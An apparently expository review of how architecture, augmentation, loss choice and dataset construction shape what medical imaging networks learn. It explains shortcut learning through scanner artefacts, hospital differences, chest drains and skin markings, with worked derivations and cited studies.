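In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared 430 small networks of four types. When they also trained the starting weights on a family of related tasks, the differences between architectures shrank and sometimes vanished. Every architecture did badly on tasks far from that family.

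In radiology, designers must decide whether a network should process a scan as a volume or slice by slice. Slices lose the connections between layers of tissue, but they let designers start from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. *Are deep models in radiomics performing better than generic models?* (Demircioğlu, 2023) reviewed 69 studies that compared deep learning with features computed by formula. On patients from the same hospital, the median gain in AUC from deep learning was 0.05 for networks that used slices and 0.02 for those that used volumes. The comparison is loose because these were different studies of different diseases, but networks that used volumes had no visible advantage, even though volumes represent the anatomy more faithfully.

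### Mirroring a patient

Flipping photographs of cats is an easy way to get more training images because the flipped photographs still show cats, but flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. Radiopaedia's *Spurious dextrocardia* describes an X-ray that someone saved back to front and then marked on the wrong side. The patient appeared to have dextrocardia, a heart on the right, and only earlier images showed that this was wrong.

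Whether mirroring matters depends on the task. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mirrors training images with a probability of one half, on the stated assumption that flipping does not change how the disease looks. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) also mirrors chest X-rays, but rotates them by only 15 degrees, compared with up to 150 for photographs of skin, which have no fixed orientation. If the training signal includes written reports, mirroring can make the image contradict the text. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023) gives the example of a report that describes the left lung.

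*RadPRISM* (2026), a system that learns from radiology reports, uses only small rotations and shifts, plus blacked-out corners to stop the network from relying on markers near the edge of the image. It masks the upper left corner with a probability of 70%, the upper right with 85%, and the lower corners never, presumably because of where the markers tend to be. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) recommends asking radiologists about every augmentation, since even a large change in brightness can hide the structure of the lung.

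Symmetry can also be approximate. In *Asymmetry between right and left optical coherence tomography images*, networks could tell scans of right retinas from mirrored scans of left ones about 90% of the time. Approximate symmetry may still be useful. In *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV*, a model uses eye movements to work out which ear is causing a patient's vertigo. Adding mirrored recordings raised its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 91.6% to 94.0%.

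Leaving out mirroring also has consequences. The developers of TotalSegmentator, a widely used program that outlines more than 100 structures on CT scans, removed it because the model otherwise could not tell left from right. *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS* (Rassekh, 2026) ran the program on 180 abdominal scans and their mirror images, flipped the second set of outlines back, and measured how much the two sets overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The program found the mirrored kidneys and reasonably named them by the side they were now on. But the average overlap was almost 0 for the spleen, the gallbladder and the inferior vena cava (the large vein that drains the lower body), and below 0.4 for the liver. The program relied much more on where an organ usually is than on what it looks like. In one scan, it labelled much of the liver as spleen and the spleen as liver.

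### The loss, the labels and the patients

The loss determines which mistakes matter most. Suppose a designer counts a missed case c times as heavily as a false alarm. If a patient has the disease with probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p with a referral and c × p without one, so referral is better whenever p is above 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when both mistakes count equally and 10% when c = 9. The right value of c can't be learned from images, because it depends on how bad it is to miss the disease and how much harm an unnecessary referral does.

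Some losses don't use diagnoses. In contrastive learning, the loss is lower when the network gives similar representations to two images that count as a match. *MedAug* (2021) uses information about the patients to decide which chest X-rays match. If two X-rays of the same patient count as a match, training discourages features that differ between them. This helps if the patient was standing differently, but hurts if the patient developed pneumonia between the two X-rays.

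Designers also choose what the label means. *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* pairs 71,589 X-rays with echocardiograms, ultrasound scans of the heart, from within the same year. The labels can therefore include abnormalities that a radiologist would miss on the X-ray, as long as the heart did not change much between the two tests. Radiology reports, the source of *RadPRISM*'s training signal, are easier to get because radiologists write them anyway. But a radiologist writes a report to answer another doctor's question, and may leave out a finding that seems unimportant or is already known. A program that treats findings the report doesn't mention as absent would then label the patient healthy.

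Finally, designers decide whose images to collect. About 1 person in 10,000 has situs inversus totalis, in which the chest and abdominal organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. Rassekh also tested CADS, a model that another group trained on 22,022 CT volumes without mirroring them. If those volumes came from a random sample of people, about two would show the condition. CADS failed in the same way as TotalSegmentator, and largely on the same scans.

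Ten times as many scans would add only about 20 patients with situs inversus. A designer who knew about the condition could instead mirror ordinary scans and swap the left and right labels on paired organs, which would probably help a great deal. Networks also don't always fail on these patients. In *Accelerating cardiac diffusion tensor imaging with deep learning-based tensor de-noising*, one network produced implausible heart fibres for a patient with the condition, while another preserved the reversed pattern.

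### Learned features against formulas in radiology

Radiomics uses formulas to compute many features from a scan, such as a tumour's size, shape, brightness and texture. Demircioğlu calls these features generic because the formulas are the same for every disease. The features contain less medical knowledge than a count of microaneurysms, although a person or program still has to outline the tumour first. The table gives his review's results separately for patients from the same hospital as the training data (internal) and patients from elsewhere (external).

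| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 66 | 20 |
| Deep learning better | 49 (74%) | 13 (65%) |
| Formulas better | 13 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| No difference | 4 (6%) | 3 (15%) |
| Median AUC gain from deep learning | 0.045 | 0.025 |

Learned features usually performed better, but by small margins. The studies were also small. Those with a separate internal test group had a median of 196 patients for training and 73 for testing. An AUC of 0.8 measured on 73 patients, half of them with the disease, has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the typical gain. Testing both models on the same patients removes some of that noise. Demircioğlu also warns that publication bias and leakage of test data into training could have distorted the comparison.

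Models that combined both kinds of feature beat the better of the two single-kind models in 20 of 28 internal comparisons and 5 of 8 external ones. This suggests that the formulas added information the networks had not learned, which is plausible with so few patients to train on.

Scanner effects can also distort features computed from hand-written formulas, even though nobody fitted the formulas to one hospital's images. Suppose a second scanner records each brightness value v as a × v + b, plus random noise with variance s². The average brightness of a tumour changes from m to a × m + b, and the variance, a crude measure of texture, changes from t to a² × t + s². If the sicker patients also tend to go to the noisier scanner, the variance becomes a spurious predictor of the label, and a classifier will give it weight.

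Radiomics programs try to limit this by first sorting brightness values into bins so that the features depend less on noise, according to Demircioğlu, who adds that it is unclear which of the two usual methods works better for a given dataset. Dividing the range from darkest to brightest into a fixed number of bins cancels a and b. But it leaves some of the noise and discards absolute brightness, which on a CT scan indicates how dense the tissue is. SmartEye's adjustment of colour and brightness served a similar purpose.

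One advantage of formulas is that anyone can work out in advance how a new scanner will affect their output. Deep learning's lead is smaller on external patients, which might mean that formulas generalize slightly better to new hospitals, but 20 comparisons are too few to tell, and hospitals differ in much besides their scanners.

### Theory in the data

Philosophers of science call a practice theory-laden if it depends on the theory of its field. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) ask which steps of machine learning require expert knowledge. They reject both the view that machine learning is free of theory and the view that it needs expert knowledge at every stage.

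Termine and colleagues start from a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Writing its equations requires some immunology. For example, the model has no path from infected back to susceptible because it assumes that people who recover are immune. But an engineer can train a network on brain scans without knowing any neuroscience, using the same gradient descent that would work for share prices. Termine and colleagues call this kind of step theory-indifferent, meaning that domain knowledge can help but is not required. Feature design used to require it. Researchers who wanted to predict psychiatric disorders measured the thickness of the cortex because they knew it was relevant. When the network learns the features instead, this step also becomes theory-indifferent.

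The data still contains theory, because people who build a scientific database organise it by the concepts of their field. Those concepts shape the predictions of any model trained on the database, even if the engineers never think about them. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection. In the retinal network, the theory came from the doctors' labels. Scientists also need domain knowledge when they want to use a model for more than prediction, because they have to relate what it has learned to what they already know.

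This account explains how the weak claim about learned features can be true while the strong one is false. But its standard for calling a step theory-indifferent is weak, because it requires only that someone could build an accurate model without domain knowledge. A network trained without examples of mirrored anatomy can be accurate for almost every patient, and the missing knowledge becomes apparent only with a patient whose liver is on the left.

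## Why training picks up features that only happen to predict the label

Gradient descent lowers the loss, which depends only on the network's outputs and the labels. Suppose one network grades retinal photographs by counting microaneurysms, and another grades them by the green rim that the hospital's camera leaves on its images. If both give the same outputs on the training photographs, they have the same loss, even though only the microaneurysms are a sign of disease. Training favours patterns that predict the label well and are easy for the network to extract.

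### Digits, stars and lipstick

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used three image tasks to show that fully connected networks with five hidden layers can learn features that only happen to predict the label. For one task, they joined 50,000 small photographs of objects to handwritten digits, so that both the object and the digit indicated the label. After training, most of the first layer's weight was on the digit's pixels.

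For another task, the researchers added a small star to the upper left corner of 1,000 photographs, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star covered about 0.6% of each image, yet the network relied on it alone.

A variant with 500 planes and 53 trucks shows that test accuracy can be misleading. Early in training, when its features had hardly changed, the network fitted nearly all the training images and had a test accuracy of about 80%. With further training, the first layer's weights shifted towards the star and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. The test images had stars too, so accuracy rose because the network got better at detecting the star, not at recognising vehicles.

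The experimenters planted the digits and the stars, but a network can also pick up such features when nobody has planted them. A network trained on 40,000 celebrity photographs recognised lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, accuracy dropped by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. A likely explanation is that people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up as well.

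The comparison is slightly uneven because the experimenters chose which eye pixels to replace using the average gradient outer product, which identifies the inputs that most affect the output. Still, a network that detected lipstick from the lips should have lost far more than 4 points once every face had the same lips.

### How a spurious feature slows down the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out how much an easy spurious feature slows the learning of a core one. In their setting, the label is 1 or −1, the core feature always matches it, and the spurious feature matches it in a fraction λ of cases. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification. It turns the network's output into a probability for each label and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Each example's contribution to the weight update is therefore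 proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label.

Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else. Its loss is then lowest if it gives probability λ to whichever label the spurious feature indicates. When the feature agrees with the true label, the wrong label gets probability 1 − λ. When it disagrees, the wrong label gets λ. Multiplying each by how often it happens gives the pull towards the core feature:

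*agreeing cases: λ × (1 − λ)*

*disagreeing cases: (1 − λ) × λ*

The total is 2λ(1 − λ). If the spurious feature were useless, λ and the total would both be 0.5. Dividing the first total by the second gives 4λ(1 − λ), the factor by which the gradient towards the core feature shrinks. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 photographs.

| λ | Pull from agreeing photographs | Pull from disagreeing photographs | Total | Factor |
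|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 × 0.5 = 250 | 500 × 0.5 = 250 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 180 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 | 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 | 19.8 | 0.04 |

At λ = 0.99, the ten photographs in which the features disagree contribute as much to the gradient as the other 990 combined. When both features point to the right label, a correction strengthens both. When they disagree, it strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. The two groups' effects on the spurious feature therefore cancel, while their effects on the core feature add up. Without the ten exceptions, training would keep strengthening the spurious feature, and the gradient towards everything else would fall towards zero.

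Squared error leads to the same factor. The best output is 2λ − 1 times the spurious feature, which leaves an error of 2(1 − λ) in agreeing cases and 2λ in disagreeing ones. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these errors add up to 4λ(1 − λ) times their total at λ = 0.5.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a network that divides neatly into a part that has fully learned the spurious feature and a remainder whose output is still about zero. It therefore describes the moment when the core feature starts to emerge. The slowdown eases later, as the core output grows.

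Qiu and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data in which both features were parities, or both were functions that a network can learn one step at a time. With fresh examples at every step, training time hardly changed until λ reached about 0.8 and then rose steeply. The formula alone does not predict this threshold, since the factor at 0.8 is still 0.64. They suggest that it arises because the spurious feature has the larger gradient at the start only if its correlation with the label is strong enough, and because units that have learned it thoroughly are hard to change. Even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. On fixed training sets of tens of thousands of examples, however, networks ended up worse when the correlation was strong.

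Learning the core feature does not remove the spurious one, because the spurious feature keeps lowering the loss as long as the core feature leaves any doubt. For example, with λ = 0.9, suppose the core feature alone would make a network 99% sure of the right label. The loss is lowest if the spurious feature raises this to 99.7% when it agrees with the label and lowers it to 97.0% when it does not. That does little harm on a clear photograph. But if a photograph is too blurred to show lesions, the spurious feature alone would decide the grade, with 75% confidence.

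### Why the easier feature comes first

The calculation assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to predict the label from that feature as well as possible. The boundary needs one piece if one class has high values and the other has low values, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

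In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature and 49 more complex features, whose values fell into five bands with alternating labels. Each feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The networks could still learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple feature was removed. Similarly, four standard image networks trained on digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks ignored the vehicles, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

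In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right, but they scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples. They must have memorised most of the exceptions, where the simple feature was wrong, one by one instead of learning the complex features. Once a network has memorised an exception, that example no longer changes the weights, so on a finite dataset the exceptions can stop influencing training before the network learns the core feature.

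Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used these artificial datasets, with images in which the features were obvious, because they had no general definition of a feature. Their paper supplies one for networks with one hidden layer.

Gradient starvation is how the feature favored by simplicity bias slows the learning of other features. Once a network can classify an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) measures the same effect in a particular case.

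*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and other common adjustments did not restore the curved boundary.

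They formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples, assuming cross-entropy loss and lazy training, in which the weights barely move. They also note that starvation can help if the dominant feature is equally reliable on new data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that may be noise.

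*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) objects that "strength" in this theory mixes two properties. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, which depends on factors such as the feature's size in an image and how many non-linear steps are needed to recover it.

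One experiment separated the effect of how well a feature predicts the label from the effect of its scale in the input. It used synthetic data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a larger scale. Even the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent, so the experiment measured how far each network's reliance exceeded that level. Reliance was clearly excessive when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature. The excess grew with network depth and was larger in networks with non-linear activation functions than in linear ones.

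Size alone had a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and an 18-layer convolutional network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. The relation between colour and label was equally simple for both shapes, so simplicity measured by the number of boundary pieces can't explain the result. It is better to treat simplicity as one of several things that make a feature available.

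One theory of wide two-layer networks describes the trade-off between a feature's accuracy and its scale in the input. With the ReLU activation function, max(z, 0), the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance from each class's average to the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it relies on approximations such as little variation within each class.

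In linear networks, the same theory finds no availability bias at all. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks can favour shortcuts for another reason, namely that some groups of examples are much larger than others. Their data consists of clusters, most of them formed around the shortcut. Features that match the large clusters are learned faster, and they can also keep more influence once training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of one cluster is

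*weight = πm / (v + πm²)*

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m = 1, two clusters in which the features agree hold 47.5% of the data each, and two in which they disagree hold 2.5% each. With v = 1, the weights are 0.32 for the large clusters and 0.024 for the small ones, a ratio of 13. With v = 0.001, the ratio is only 1.04. Tight clusters let the network fit every group almost exactly, while broad ones force a compromise in which the larger groups count for more. The two theories are compatible, because Hermann and colleagues assumed little variation within classes and changed the scale of features, not the size of groups.

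Lim and colleagues also correct an explanation that attributes shortcuts mainly to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing examples away from the boundary, and a shortcut can be an easy way to do this. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed a penalty on large outputs to stop one feature from blocking the learning of another. Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks a very strong penalty leads to the same boundary as squared error, which still favours the large clusters. Pushing examples away from the boundary is therefore one of several causes of shortcuts.

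For real images, the researchers measured availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the directions in which a network learns fastest. In two standard datasets, labels based on the shortcut were more available than the true labels. This is weaker evidence than the theorems, because the researchers had found the shortcut labels by looking at what trained networks predicted.

### Networks usually learn the core feature as well

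*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether networks learn core features when a shortcut is available. A network that had not learned them would do badly on test images with the shortcut removed. The paper used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-performing group of test images, first with the usual backgrounds and then with plain grey ones.

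| Training images | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without a single bird on the wrong background recognised the birds once the background was removed. The last row also shows that a low worst-group score does not prove that a network uses a shortcut. A network trained without backgrounds could not have learned to rely on them, yet it scored only 75.2% when they appeared.

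All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so much of their ability to recognize birds may come from that pretraining. Qiu and colleagues report that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the core feature at all.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half, which served as the shortcut, and a harder object below. When the digit always matched the label in training, every network failed completely on images where the halves disagreed, just as Shah and colleagues had found. But a simple classifier trained on the network's final features could still identify the lower object accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, though not when it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of training images, the classifier succeeded for all three kinds of object, almost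 as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

Networks that rely on spurious features do so largely because their last layer gives those features too much weight. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) compared standard training with a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with the other method. After only the last layer of each network was refitted on balanced data, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays, specialised training never improved the refitted networks by more than 1 or 2 points. The choice of architecture and pretraining mattered more.

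Qiu and colleagues suggest that refitting only the last layer can be enough because different hidden units respond to the core and spurious features, so the layer can reduce the weight on one group without affecting the other. In their artificial tasks, the hidden units split into these two groups. In a Waterbirds network, they found 135 units that mattered for the bird, 72 that mattered for the background, and only 6 that mattered for both.

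Last-layer retraining may work less well on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Lesions and artefacts are not pasted together from separate images, so a network's features for them may overlap more.

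### When a network relies on a misleading feature

A network can learn a spurious feature without relying on it much for its predictions. These results suggest that heavy reliance is more likely under the following conditions.

- The spurious feature agrees with the label in nearly all the training data. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the cost rose steeply above about 80%, though the threshold will differ elsewhere. At 100%, the labels give no reason to choose the core feature over the spurious one, and the outcome depends on which is easier.
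- It is easier to extract than the core feature, because it is larger, simpler or more uniform. A bright mark in a corner can outweigh a faint lesion that predicts the disease better.
- Few training cases break the correlation. If 1% of the 128,175 images used to develop the retinal network had done so, that would have been about 1,280 images. In a radiomics study with 196 training patients, it would be two patients.
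- The dataset is small for the network. More data from the same sources leaves λ unchanged, but it makes the exceptions harder to memorise and gives the core feature more examples from which to emerge.
- The core feature is faint in the input or missing from it.

The last condition differs from the others because more data of the same kind cannot fix it. When the labels for chest X-rays come from heart ultrasound, for example, some abnormalities may leave no trace on the X-ray. For those patients, the network can lower the loss only by using something correlated with the abnormality, such as the patient's age or the type of X-ray machine. Adding cases that break the correlation would make the network rely less on these substitutes, but it would not provide a better feature.

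## How hospital artefacts and clinical confounds enter medical models

Medical data contains many cues that a model can use in place of the signs of a disease. Sick and healthy people tend to go to different places, and doctors scan them on different machines, at different hours and after different treatments.

Some of these substitutes are artefacts. A scanner's noise pattern contains no information about a patient's lungs, and it predicts lung disease only while people with lung disease keep going to that scanner. Others are clinical confounds, facts about patients or their care that carry information about risk, such as old age, a recent fall or an urgent scan request. A model should ignore artefacts, but whether it should use a clinical confound depends on how people use the prediction.

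### Hospitals and scanners

Some real hospitals see sicker patients than others, and each hospital's equipment leaves marks on its images. These marks can mislead a network in the same way as the camera with the green rim.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They knew of no earlier study that had tested a deep learning model for radiology on data from hospitals not used in its training. They trained one network to detect pneumonia on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both, then tested each on new X-rays. The table gives the AUCs.

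| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The third network's 0.931 on the pooled test set is far above its AUC at either hospital separately. The explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If *a* is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* is the share of all other X-rays that do, then

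*AUC = ½ × (1 + a − b)*

Here *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about 0.20, which gives 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program of this kind. The network trained on both hospitals did about as well within each one as the network trained on that hospital alone, so its high pooled score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. It also had the highest AUC in Indiana, but that could be chance, since there were only 39 pneumonia cases there.

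To test this explanation, they built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The second column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each split.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
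|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals. Its AUC in Indiana was lower for every uneven split than for the even one, although the small number of cases makes the size of that drop uncertain. The gap between the last two columns is firmer evidence, because it was statistically significant for all four uneven splits and nearly zero for the even one.

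A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

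Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network sorted 6,254 of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department without an error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in the images only when they inspected them manually.

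Some of the difference between hospitals came from the labels. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. A network that recognised the hospital could therefore predict how loosely its X-rays were labelled as well as how ill its patients were.

Even machines of the same model can leave different marks on their data. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries by sending laser pulses into tissue and recording the ultrasound that comes back. Their data came from 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs, and 142 healthy volunteers, each scanned on one of two devices sold under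 the same model name.

One of the two devices had broken sensors that left streaks in its images, and some of the other's sensors responded slightly too early. Bender and colleagues corrected these faults and several others, but a network could still identify which device had produced a corrected image, with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from a patch three millimetres across, about 1% of the image, as long as it had all the wavelengths of light.

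They then chose training sets in which the disease was correlated with the device to different degrees. With equal groups, a correlation of 0.5 means that three quarters of the patients were scanned on one device and three quarters of the healthy volunteers on the other. A network trained on data with this imbalance did well only when the test data had the same imbalance. It tended to label people scanned on one device as ill and people scanned on the other as healthy. When device and disease matched perfectly in training, the device alone determined the network's predictions. Networks trained on data with no correlation treated the two devices about equally.

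The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25. With equal groups, the device would match the correct label only 62.5% of the time at that correlation, well below the roughly 80% at which the harm rose steeply in Qiu and colleagues' artificial tasks. The bias probably appeared earlier because the device was easier to recognise than the disease. The device could be identified almost perfectly, whereas the AUC for the disease was only about 0.77. The two devices were also different versions of the same model of machine, so machines of the same version might differ less.

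### Cases and controls from different collections

Each hospital in Zech and colleagues' study had patients with and without pneumonia. But a researcher who needs images of a new disease quickly may take the cases from one collection and the healthy controls from another. The researcher's choice of sources, rather than patients' behaviour, then ties the label to every difference between the collections, including the scanners, the file compression and the ages of the patients. In the formula above, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so a model can reach a perfect AUC just by recognising the source.

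In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks trained early in the pandemic on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The networks were highly accurate on held-out images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers for left and right.

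When all the cases in a dataset come from one collection and all the controls come from another, an image's source is perfectly correlated with its class. Adding more images from the same two collections, or using equal numbers of cases and controls, does not break this correlation.

*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found a similar flaw in a public collection of skin photographs, where colour calibration charts appear only beside benign lesions. Researchers pasted charts into pictures of malignant lesions and showed that classifiers had learned this association.

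### Traces of treatment and handling

In the third route, the disease itself leads to the misleading mark, because a doctor notices the illness and does something that shows up in the image. The mark may therefore predict the disease well at every hospital.

Chest drains are the standard example. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse, so doctors may insert a tube to let the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be a faint line. Zech and colleagues noted that drains often appeared in the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax, so a network could learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. In an emergency department, such a network might miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

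The labels make this mistake more likely. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the labels in ChestX-ray14, the public version of the NIH data, came from radiology reports without anyone checking each image. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found positive labels on X-rays taken after treatment.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a general form of the problem. Hidden stratification means that a label covers several subgroups that nobody has marked separately, and a model does much worse on some of them than its average suggests. For pneumothorax, the average works as follows. Let *w* be the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain, and compare every patient with the same healthy X-rays:

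*overall AUC = w × (AUC for patients with a drain) + (1 − w) × (AUC for patients without one)*

Suppose 80% of the patients have a drain, and the AUC is 0.95 with a drain and 0.70 without. The overall AUC is 0.90, which looks good but is a poor guide to performance on untreated patients. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, differences between subgroups can exceed 20%, and they are most likely in subgroups that are rare, poorly labelled or hard to distinguish.

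External validation may not reveal that a model is detecting chest drains instead of pneumothorax, because a second hospital also treats pneumothorax with drains. Zech and colleagues warned that a model relying on common medical practice could generalise well and still have little clinical use.

Ink on the skin is a similar confound. Doctors often draw around a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink is more common around melanomas. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network on photographs of the same moles with and without ink. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and caused more false alarms among the benign moles. In ordinary practice, ink does indicate that a doctor was worried about the mole, but a network that relies on it reflects the doctor's suspicion rather than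 providing independent evidence.

Protserov and colleagues found the same pattern in video of gallbladder surgery. Their networks outline where it is safe to cut and where cutting could injure the patient. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so both indicate where the zone is. The data consisted of 2,627 images from 136 institutions in 37 countries, and 94% of the images showed an instrument. This variety could not remove the correlation, because surgeons everywhere work in the safe zone.

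Researchers tested whether the networks relied on the instruments by comparing predictions for pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed. They also brightened parts of still images to imitate a moving lamp. In the worst case, changing the light could make a network relabel as safe about 5% of the pixels it had marked as dangerous. Relying on the instruments is most dangerous when the surgeon is inexperienced, because the predicted safe zone might follow a misplaced instrument.

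### When and how urgently doctors order tests

Doctors' concerns also affect the data before any treatment. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a test sooner, repeats it more often or asks for it at night. The worry reflects things the doctor has seen or heard that also predict how the patient will do.

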